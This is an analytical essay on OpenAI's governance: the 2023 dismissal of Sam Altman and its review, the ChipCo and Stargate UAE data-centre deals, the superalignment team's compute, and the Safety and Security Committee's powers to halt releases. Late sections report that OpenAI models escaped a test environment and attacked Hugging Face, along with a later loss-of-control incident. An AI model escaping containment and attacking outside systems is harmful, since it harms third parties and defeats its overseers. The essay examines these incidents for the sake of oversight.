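The departing directors agreed to leave on the condition that someone investigate their allegations. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman told two people that the mere existence of an investigation might make him look guilty, though he denies saying this. He accepted a review, and the two new directors insisted on controlling it. In December they hired the law firm WilmerHale, which had handled the internal investigations of Enron and WorldCom.

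OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. They found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and said it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman rejoined the board.

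The apparent conflict between the finding about safety and the disputes over release reviews may come from different definitions of a safety concern. The directors thought that Altman was giving them false or incomplete information, some of it about safety reviews, but they did not say that a particular model was dangerous. Murati likewise testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". But a board that can't trust what it hears about safety reviews has a safety problem, even if every model released so far has been harmless.

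It is hard to tell how the lawyers dealt with this because they wrote no report. They briefed Summers and Taylor orally, and OpenAI published about 800 words on its website. Summers and Taylor chose this approach partly on the advice of their personal attorneys, according to a person close to the inquiry. In 2017, by comparison, Uber's board published a 13-page summary of an outside investigation.

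Many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that they were shocked by how little OpenAI disclosed. Six people close to the inquiry said it seemed designed to limit transparency. Some said the investigators did not contact important figures at the company at first, and others were afraid to speak because they doubted the lawyers would protect their anonymity. One employee complained that the interviewers cared only about the days around Altman's dismissal, "and not the history of his integrity", and concluded that they wanted to acquit him.

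Some of the lawyers involved defended the review as independent, careful and comprehensive, and said it "followed the facts wherever they led". Taylor also called it thorough and independent, and said the oral briefings left "no need for a formal written report". Sutskever, who had more reason than most to resent the outcome, testified that he knew of nothing to make him doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. But oral briefings are a poor basis for later oversight, because without a written report people have to rely on conflicting accounts of who was briefed. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received a briefing, while an anonymous person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

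### How much the board's own mistakes mattered

Many people involved blame the directors more than financial pressure for the dismissal's failure. Nadella told the jury that the dismissal was "amateur city" and that he never got a clear account of what Altman had been less than candid about. Reid Hoffman, an investor in OpenAI, looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found nothing. WilmerHale's lawyers faulted the board for moving quickly, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever largely agreed, testifying that the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced and that it had accepted legal advice that "wasn't very good". He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

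The directors' worst mistake was probably their handling of Murati. She had supplied much of the evidence, and the staff knew and trusted her, so she could have explained the decision better than anyone. But the directors made her interim chief executive without making sure she would defend the dismissal. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." According to Toner, Murati thought the board first had to "legitimize" the dismissal. Murati says everything she told the directors was accurate.

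The board acted quickly and in secret to keep Altman from finding out in advance. To check the memo properly, the directors would have had to question Kwon and other executives, any of whom might have told him. Warning Microsoft or Thrive carried the same risk. If Altman had heard in time, he could have rallied the staff and investors before the vote instead of after it, and might have won over one of the four directors whose votes the dismissal needed. That risk does not explain why the board stayed so vague after Friday. It was following legal advice, but it could have told employees about the GPT-4 features and Kwon's message, which might have persuaded some of them to wait.

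A better explanation would probably have swayed Thrive and Microsoft less, because their money was at risk whether or not Altman had been candid. The directors might have done better to wait until the share sale had closed and employees had their cash, but they would then have let Thrive buy shares in a company whose chief executive they were secretly planning to fire, which could have led to a lawsuit.

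The directors of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI also had less drastic options. They could have ordered the Deployment Safety Board to report to them directly, or required their own approval for contested releases, a power that a board committee now holds. Altman might have resisted, and McCauley testified that he resisted oversight in general. But changing who received the safety panel's reports would have given Thrive little reason to suspend its investment, and organising 750 resignations over it would have been harder.

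## OpenAI's chip venture with Gulf money, and the data centres that followed

In the autumn of 2023, while OpenAI's directors were losing confidence in Sam Altman, he began recruiting for ChipCo, a venture that would build chip factories and data centres, mostly with money from Gulf states. Farrow and Marantz report that, according to one director, the board did not know about this. If that was true of the whole board, then it was true of Ilya Sutskever, a board member who led the superalignment team with Jan Leike.

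### Who heard about ChipCo, and how

In February 2024, three months after the board fired and rehired Altman, The Wall Street Journal described the plan and put its cost at $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Altman joked on Twitter, "fk it why not 8". Even $5 trillion was 58 times the $86 billion at which Thrive had been about to value OpenAI.

Many employees learned about the plan from the newspaper. "Everyone was, like, 'Wait, what?'" Leike recalled in a passage Mowshowitz quotes from Farrow and Marantz's article. At an internal meeting, Altman insisted that safety teams had been "looped in". Leike messaged him, urging him not to give the false impression that the venture had approval.

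Leike, the named witness in this account, later joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. He was well placed to know whether his own team had approved ChipCo, but he may not have known whether Altman had told somebody else who worked on safety.

Both men could have been right about the facts. Altman may well have mentioned the venture to a member of a safety team, and one e-mail or a remark in a meeting is enough to loop somebody in. That would be notice, the weakest of the four degrees of say. Leike objected to how his colleagues would interpret Altman's claim.

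Approval tells other people something that notice doesn't. Imagine an employee who thinks there is an even chance that the venture is dangerous. She believes that her company's safety team, if it reviewed such plans, would wrongly approve 20% of the dangerous ones and rightly approve 90% of the harmless ones. (All these numbers are invented.) If she hears that the team approved the venture, her estimate of the danger should fall to

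$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.18$$

Her estimate should stay at 50% if she hears only that someone told the team about it. If she takes "looped in" to mean "approved", she will be far too reassured, although nobody told her anything strictly false.

The confusion also hurts the safety team. If it objects to the venture later, colleagues will think it has changed its mind. If the venture goes wrong, the team will get part of the blame for a decision it never made.

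An employee would also have had difficulty checking what Altman told the meeting. Helen Toner could check his assurances about GPT-4 against the safety panel's documents, but a panel that reviews models has no obvious reason to keep documents on a plan to raise trillions of dollars. If OpenAI had required a safety sign-off for ventures like ChipCo, anyone at the meeting could have asked who had given it.

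In Altman's defence, ChipCo was still a proposal, and few chief executives ask for internal approval before sounding out investors. The plan might also have been impossible to review, because its partners, sites and price were all unsettled. But Leike, in his reported message, asked only that Altman not claim an approval the safety teams hadn't given. He did not demand a veto, and Altman could have agreed to his request without harming the venture.

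### What Leike's team could enforce

While Altman was seeking trillions of dollars' worth of new chips, Leike's team was struggling to get the compute OpenAI had promised it in July 2023. The promise was 20% of OpenAI's compute, and by most accounts the team got far less.

The promise grew out of an earlier idea Altman had talked about, which was to endow a prize for research on keeping AI under control. In the spring of 2023 he stopped mentioning the prize and argued for an in-house team. Leike later called the team "a pretty effective retention tool".

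Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company had worded its pledge loosely. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", and one of his sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate this. The source offered three possible readings, which the table shows as percentages of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The exact split in the last row is an example.

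| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

The team would get four times as much under the first reading as under either of the others. The 1% to 2% the team reportedly got would break the promise under the first reading. Under the last reading, OpenAI would have been on schedule, and Leike could not have shown a breach before the fourth year.

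On the middle reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise with 2% of its total compute if, for example, that total had tripled since July 2023, because 2% would then equal 6% of the original amount. But all of Kahn's half-dozen sources said the team never got close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023.

OpenAI set a compute budget for each group every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between budgets. Kahn's sources said the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati and others took part in the decisions. Leike could apply again or complain, but he could not overrule the decisions.

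For a while the team had some authority through Sutskever. Kahn's sources described him as its only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for compute. He never returned to work after the board rehired Altman. Five sources said that the compute shortage then got worse, while another said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true. If the team had been getting compute because of Sutskever's standing, it lost that compute because he had voted to fire Altman, a vote unrelated to the team's research.

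OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. One member of the team told Farrow and Marantz that most of its compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips", though OpenAI denies keeping better chips for profitable work.

An executive might have had an honest reason to refuse, since one could reasonably doubt that so small a team could use 20% of the compute. The team had about 25 people when it ended, and that share may have been worth more than $1 billion, or $40 million for each of them. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weak model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held up its more ambitious ideas, so it seems to have had uses for more.

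OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. The company then disbanded the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and described a different approach, with more testing of the models OpenAI was developing and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. Such testing gives safety staff a natural role in decisions about releases, but no particular reason to join executives' discussions about where to build data centres.

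### From ChipCo to Abu Dhabi

According to Farrow and Marantz, the Biden administration refused to agree to ChipCo. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that the administration's export rules already required government approval for every sale of advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Altman therefore needed US government approval for any large Gulf project that relied on American chips, whatever his own staff thought.

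Parts of the idea survived under President Trump. In January 2025 OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank launched Stargate, a joint venture to build data centres in the United States. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, also took part. In May, when Trump visited the Gulf, the American and Emirati governments agreed on a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power.

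The first gigawatt of the campus is called Stargate UAE. The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi* sets out the terms. G42, an Emirati AI company, pays for the data centre, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The UAE may import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year and in return helps to build equivalent capacity in the United States. OpenAI's partner is close to being a foreign government, because G42's controlling owner, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

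Stargate UAE resembles the plan for ChipCo in that a Gulf state pays for computing power, but it is far smaller and buys its chips from Nvidia instead of making them. The first gigawatt costs about $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, so five trillion dollars would pay for about 167 such data centres.

The campus's first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned total, should come online by the end of 2026, and the rest was still only planned in late October, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reported, when the companies announced this first phase, that it would probably hold 100,000 Nvidia chips. At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does.

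The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, has also changed the plan. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops.

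Reuters' sources say the campus will probably become a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground, with defences against drones and missiles. The first phase should go ahead at the current site, with some extra protection. G42 told Reuters work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI spoke of "good progress". An executive at a state-owned AI company said construction "never stopped", according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

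OpenAI has meanwhile tied itself more closely to its Emirati partners. On 2 November 2026 it announced a multi-year partnership with G42 and the state oil company ADNOC, which will use OpenAI's models to plan oil production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A safety team that wanted OpenAI to pull out of Abu Dhabi would now be asking it to damage its relationship with a customer as well as with its data-centre host.

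### Security at the site, and the case for building there

American officials worried about China long before any missiles landed. US intelligence agencies had warned about the UAE's relationship with Beijing, and G42 reportedly had ties to Huawei, the Chinese maker of chips and telecoms equipment. A Chinese company could misuse chips in Abu Dhabi without smuggling them out, by renting time on them over the internet and training a model remotely. Guards at the data centre would not prevent this.

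Theft of model weights is a more direct problem for OpenAI. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without any safeguards OpenAI runs around it. An article in Just Security argues that weights hosted in the Gulf may now be harder to protect from hackers, because the US government has less visibility and legal authority there than before it relaxed its export rules in July 2026.

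The case for building in the UAE was strong in 2025 because the country had cheap energy, plenty of capital and a government that could get large projects finished. According to an estimate in Just Security, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre there took about 22 months before the war, compared with two years in the United States. The case was also diplomatic, because the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American technology. If it keeps that promise, American companies will supply a large buyer that might otherwise have turned to Huawei.

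The war has weakened the economic part of this case. A Just Security article assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. The delay would extend the 22 months to 28, longer than in the United States, and the insurance would cost $150 million a year on a $30 billion data centre. Under these assumptions, the returns would probably be lower than those of building in America.

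OpenAI may not mind very much, because G42 is paying for the building and would bear most of the loss from a poor return, while OpenAI would still get computing capacity. The attacks have not deterred the Emiratis either. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran tried and failed to create hesitation about such projects, and that commentators were wrong to declare the Gulf's AI ambitions over. His argument explains why the campus will probably get built, but it does not make the site any safer for the models that run there.

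A safety team with a say in the deal in May 2025 could have asked for specific changes without trying to block it. It might have wanted OpenAI to keep the weights of its most capable models off the site, or to control who else could rent the chips. It might also have asked for several smaller sites instead of one campus near an air base. The UAE is now considering that last change, after the attacks and with construction under way. Because the air base was already there, it would have been ordinary to ask about physical security, even though it would be unfair to expect AI researchers to have foreseen a war.

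### Who could have stopped the campus

Reuters and Just Security describe the roles of ministries, chipmakers, investors and construction partners in the Gulf projects, but neither mentions a review by OpenAI's safety staff or by a safety committee of its board. OpenAI could have held a review privately, and news reports about geopolitics would be unlikely to mention it. Still, OpenAI had a reason to publicise one, because critics were asking whether the site was secure.

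The US government did have a veto, and for a time it used it. Sellers needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE. The bureau could grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and sellers could not ship the chips until it had decided.

Trump's visit in May 2025 did not change this, even though his administration had just scrapped a stricter Biden-era rule. The Commerce Department approved no large shipment to G42 until November, when it authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for G42 and the Saudi company Humain. These were enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, half the size of Stargate UAE's first phase. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year. The department reportedly withheld approval until the UAE fulfilled its promises to invest in America, and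 it imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements" on the sale.

These delays show that the power to veto a project can change it without stopping it. The campus went ahead, but more slowly and with security terms the buyer had to accept. Leike's message about ChipCo, by comparison, could at most change how Altman described the plan.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department gave up much of this leverage through a new rule. According to Just Security, the rule offers G42 and the Emirati government "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, seems at first to contradict this. It concludes that the rule does not generally ease exports of advanced chips to the UAE.

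The rule itself, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), supports both. Sellers still need a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list, which includes UAE government agencies, certain American AI companies with their subsidiaries, and two Emirati AI companies. G42 is evidently one of the two, since Just Security describes it as a main beneficiary. The government has therefore waived the licence requirement for the buyers that want the most chips and kept it for smaller ones.

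Morgan Lewis points out that approved buyers still face separate restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users, and that a seller who knowingly helps to divert chips still breaks the law. But according to Just Security, the limits on remote access from China were conditions of the earlier licences, so they lapse when nobody needs a licence. The bureau can still punish violations it finds out about, but it can no longer make the buyer show beforehand who will use the chips.

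A government veto is also a poor substitute for a safety team's because its reach is limited. Export controls apply to chips that leave the country, so they gave the bureau no say over Stargate's data centres in the United States. Gulf money coming in may fall under another government body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews some foreign investments in technology companies. Morgan Lewis thinks the July rule may exempt the UAE government itself from some of the mandatory filings.

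The officials who hold the veto also have their own purposes. They asked about China, military ties and Emirati investment, which are legitimate concerns for a government. They had little reason to ask whether OpenAI would become so dependent on a partner's money that it could no longer afford to hold back a model. They may have had private interests as well. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a $500 million stake in a cryptocurrency business that Trump's family had started together with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. A Just Security article suggests that such ties may have helped the UAE get the July rule. It offers no direct evidence of an exchange, and the rule cites the UAE's support in the war and its work on export controls. Even so, the purchase is a reason not to treat the government's consent as an independent judgment that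 the deal was safe.

The waiver for the two Emirati companies is temporary. They have until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define. If they don't, they must apply to stay on the list to the bureau, which can refuse.

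## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors on the nonprofit's board, can stop the release of a model. This is probably the clearest veto that any safety body at an AI company has. The committee's published powers concern models. They may or may not extend to a share sale, a data centre or a government contract, and OpenAI has not released the documents that would settle the question.

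The nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in September 2024. Altman left the committee that year, which observers saw as making it more independent (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to keep the nonprofit in control. They agreed not to object to the restructuring only after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said the conditions largely confirmed authority the committee already had.

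### The committee's powers on paper

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee's work includes "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the companies it controls, "with respect to model development and deployment". The committee can require safety measures, including "halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The matching conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describe the committee as "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues".

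The committee's power to halt a release is a blocking right. The California memorandum also required the company and the nonprofit to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which is closer to a sign-off right. "Effective" might mean that executives must get the committee's approval before they act, or only that the committee can stop them if it hears of their plans. OpenAI has not published the contract.

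On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Suppose delaying a model by a month would cost $500 million in sales (an invented figure) and slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the lower risk, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the lost sales.

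Directors might still be able to consider the $500 million by arguing that it matters to humanity as well as to shareholders, since OpenAI's founders decided in 2017 that the mission would need far more money than donors could give. A judge might reject that argument, but the wording does not clearly rule it out.

Critics disagreed about the value of the conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal. Another critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever made the business follow its values. The nonprofit's board tried to do so in 2023 by firing Altman, but the attempt failed, so it hardly weakens Weissman's point.

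### Whether those powers reach a deal

OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue, as Not For Private Gain (2026) points out in a September update. It also has not published the board's 2024 decision on the committee's powers. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the short summary in the California memorandum, which applies more clearly to some deals than to others.

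Government contracts fit the committee's authority fairly well. When OpenAI supplies a model to an army or a ministry, it is deploying that model, so the committee could plausibly review the safeguards and block the deployment. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's 2026 contract with the Pentagon.

Data centres fall partly within the committee's remit. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's concerns include the security of model weights, and OpenAI's rules for its more dangerous models call for physical and data-centre security and continuous vetting of outside suppliers. The committee could probably forbid OpenAI to put a powerful model's weights in Abu Dhabi until the site was secure, but it would have much weaker grounds for stopping the contract to build there. Still, a data centre that can't hold OpenAI's best models is worth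 less to the company, so executives who expected the committee to object would have reason to consult it before signing.

Financing fits the wording worst, because a loan or a share sale is not a practice for developing or deploying models. It would stretch that wording a long way to argue that a loan with heavy repayments would undermine OpenAI's safety practices by pushing it to release models too early.

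The nonprofit's full board has some power over financing that the committee lacks. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action, including selling material assets, changing the company's stated mission, and, with some exceptions for acquisitions, issuing shares that carry a vote on who sits on the board. Borrowing money, signing a long contract for compute, and selling ordinary shares are not on the list. Even a round as large as the $122 billion OpenAI raised from investors in March 2026 needs the nonprofit's approval only if its terms involve one of the six actions.

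The directors' duty to consider only the mission may cover more than the committee's powers do, since it applies to safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", with no mention of model development. If a director persuaded the others that a foreign data centre was a security issue, they would have to settle that issue without regard to profit. But they have a reason to treat a profitable lease as a purely commercial matter. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and object, but he has no vote there. The California Attorney General could take a dispute over the memorandum to court, probably long after OpenAI had signed the lease.

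### From safety staff to the committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a dangerous model passes through several people before it reaches the committee, and only one of them can stop it. The framework covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: making biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research.

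Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model would make existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI may not release it without strong safeguards. A Critical model would create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI must protect such a model even while developing it, and "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

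Safety staff test a new model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides.

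| Who | Role | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Test the model and report the results | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends whether and how to release the model | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Chief executive or delegate | Makes the company's final decision | The Safety and Security Committee or the nonprofit's board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can demand reports, require safeguards or halt a release | Probably the nonprofit's full board, by changing the committee's powers after notifying California |

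The Safety Advisory Group's role is advisory, although it approves the company's descriptions of each threat and settles doubtful cases about which models the framework covers. OpenAI states that executives can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Executives also appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. This arrangement makes one identifiable person responsible for each release and prevents a panel from stalling a decision indefinitely. But a chair who often recommends delay can expect to be replaced, and executives who overrule the group have no obvious reason to point this out to the committee.

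The group can also recommend "longer-term changes or investments" needed to keep future models safe. This is the closest the framework comes to covering infrastructure. For example, the group might propose an isolated data centre for testing dangerous models. Executives can reject its proposals, and it cannot use this power to block a data centre.

The framework dates from April 2025, six months before the restructuring, so it doesn't describe the committee's current powers or mention that OpenAI now has a separate nonprofit and company. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no new version appears to have come out by early December. In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain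 criticizes it for omitting the promise to halt development at the Critical level. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the narrower framework, so breaking the stronger promises in the older one carries less legal risk.

### Two delays and a training pause

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held back a model, because its proceedings were confidential. When he had to answer under oath in *Musk v. Altman* six months later, he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for the answers had delayed the release. He added that nobody had objected.

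His testimony is the best public evidence that a safety body at OpenAI can delay the company's business. The committee's requests for information may be the more telling part, because a release had to wait for the answers even if the committee had not proved that the model was dangerous.

Kolter was also describing his own committee, and the public account of his testimony doesn't identify the models, the length of the delays or the reasons for them. OpenAI's executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because the delays hardly mattered, as with a three-day delay to a minor release. Kolter also spoke of requesting delays, although the committee has the power to order them. Executives may grant every request because they expect an order if they refuse, but outsiders can't confirm this unless a request is refused.

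The longest known interruption came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

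On 18 August OpenAI also reported that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was also responding to a July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said the remaining work would stay stopped until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

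The pause shows that safety tests can interrupt valuable work at OpenAI. Executives could not judge Astra's hacking skills themselves, so they relied on the people who ran the tests, and a rule from 2025 already specified what should follow a bad result. This gave the testers some authority but not a veto, because executives announced the pause and, as far as the public record shows, also decided on it. Press accounts of the pause do not mention the committee, which may or may not have asked for it.

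Executives also decided when to resume training. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so. The campaign argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could reply that the framework required it to specify safeguards, that it did specify some, and that they work equally well whichever document lists them. That reply is reasonable given the framework's wording, but the purpose of writing safeguards down in advance is to avoid having to design them while a finished model is waiting.

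OpenAI has stopped work at least once more since then, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a security incident in September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A Critical rating does not permanently bar a model's release. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical in cybersecurity, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

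OpenAI has since proposed a stricter rule for itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. If a named body had to accept the documents, that body would have a sign-off right over training, which would apply earlier than a veto over releases does. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, and is still working on a framework to make the practice binding.

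All of these interruptions lasted days or weeks. OpenAI could probably move most of the idle chips to other projects for that long. If it had to stop its largest training runs for a year, it would still owe payments on the data centres it had ordered for them. The deals that executives sign therefore help determine how long a pause the company can afford, even though the committee has no clear right to review those deals.

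### What the committee hears, and who works for it

Kolter receives everything that the company's directors receive, and has a right to any further safety information that reaches them. This right doesn't help him learn about a problem that executives haven't told the directors about. The committee can also demand reports from executives, but it needs to know what to ask for. For example, Helen Toner knew to ask for the safety panel's documents in 2022 because Altman had told her about an approval that she could check.

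The Hugging Face incident was a hard test of this arrangement. Some staff saw warning signs in the weeks before the attack but did not grasp how serious the signs were. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation, but has not said whether the committee heard about any of these signs before the attack. If it learned of them only afterwards, it could not have used its powers in time, however strong they are.

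A larger staff would help the committee find such problems for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and it had only four in November 2025. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works full-time on helping them oversee the company. The nonprofit announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and still had no chief executive in September. The nonprofit's chair, Bret Taylor, testified that it is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". In 2025, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff, and ten months later he signed the critical update.

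The campaign can only report what is public, and OpenAI may have lent the committee employees without announcing it. The company must also give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. So if the committee lacks staff, that is probably at least partly because the board has not insisted on getting them.

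The nonprofit's board might be slow to insist because almost all its members are also directors of the company. The nonprofit had ten directors at the time of the campaign's count, and in September 2026 all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Six of the ten had business ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres, and David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, run companies that are large OpenAI customers.

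These ties matter more for deals than for releases. About two months after the 2025 agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements. Conflict-of-interest rules may require directors to step aside in such cases, though OpenAI has not published the details of its policy. Stepping aside would address the financial conflict, but it would not give anyone the job of asking whether the contract will make it harder to delay a model.

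OpenAI has since added one director who is an expert on AI safety, Paul Christiano, who joined the committee and the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, on 9 September 2026. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's centre for AI standards. The Foundation says that in his government job he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. He attends the company's board as an observer, without a vote. Christiano is likely to understand a worrying test result faster than most directors would, but he has kept another job, so his appointment doesn't solve the problem of directors' limited time.

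His appointment also met the requirement that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director sit only on the nonprofit's board. Nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards.

The company's first annual report on its progress towards the mission could answer many of these questions. OpenAI agreed to publish such a report at least once a year, and a year had passed by late October 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to describe when the committee has used its powers, what it heard about the recent incidents and how many people work for it. The agreements do not require that much detail, so OpenAI could satisfy them with a report that reveals nothing new about the committee's work.

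A lawsuit may reveal more about the committee. On 16 November California sued OpenAI's nonprofit and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a company culture that he said put growth and fast model development ahead of safety. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has investigated the attack openly. No court has tested the allegations. The state based its case on consumer protection and public nuisance law, not on the 2025 memorandum. But since the nonprofit is a defendant, lawyers may well ask for the committee's records.

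### Where safety staff reported in 2026

The committee kept its formal powers, but Altman, who makes OpenAI's largest deals, gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams it depends on. The Information reported that he told employees in March 2026 that he was making the change to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale".

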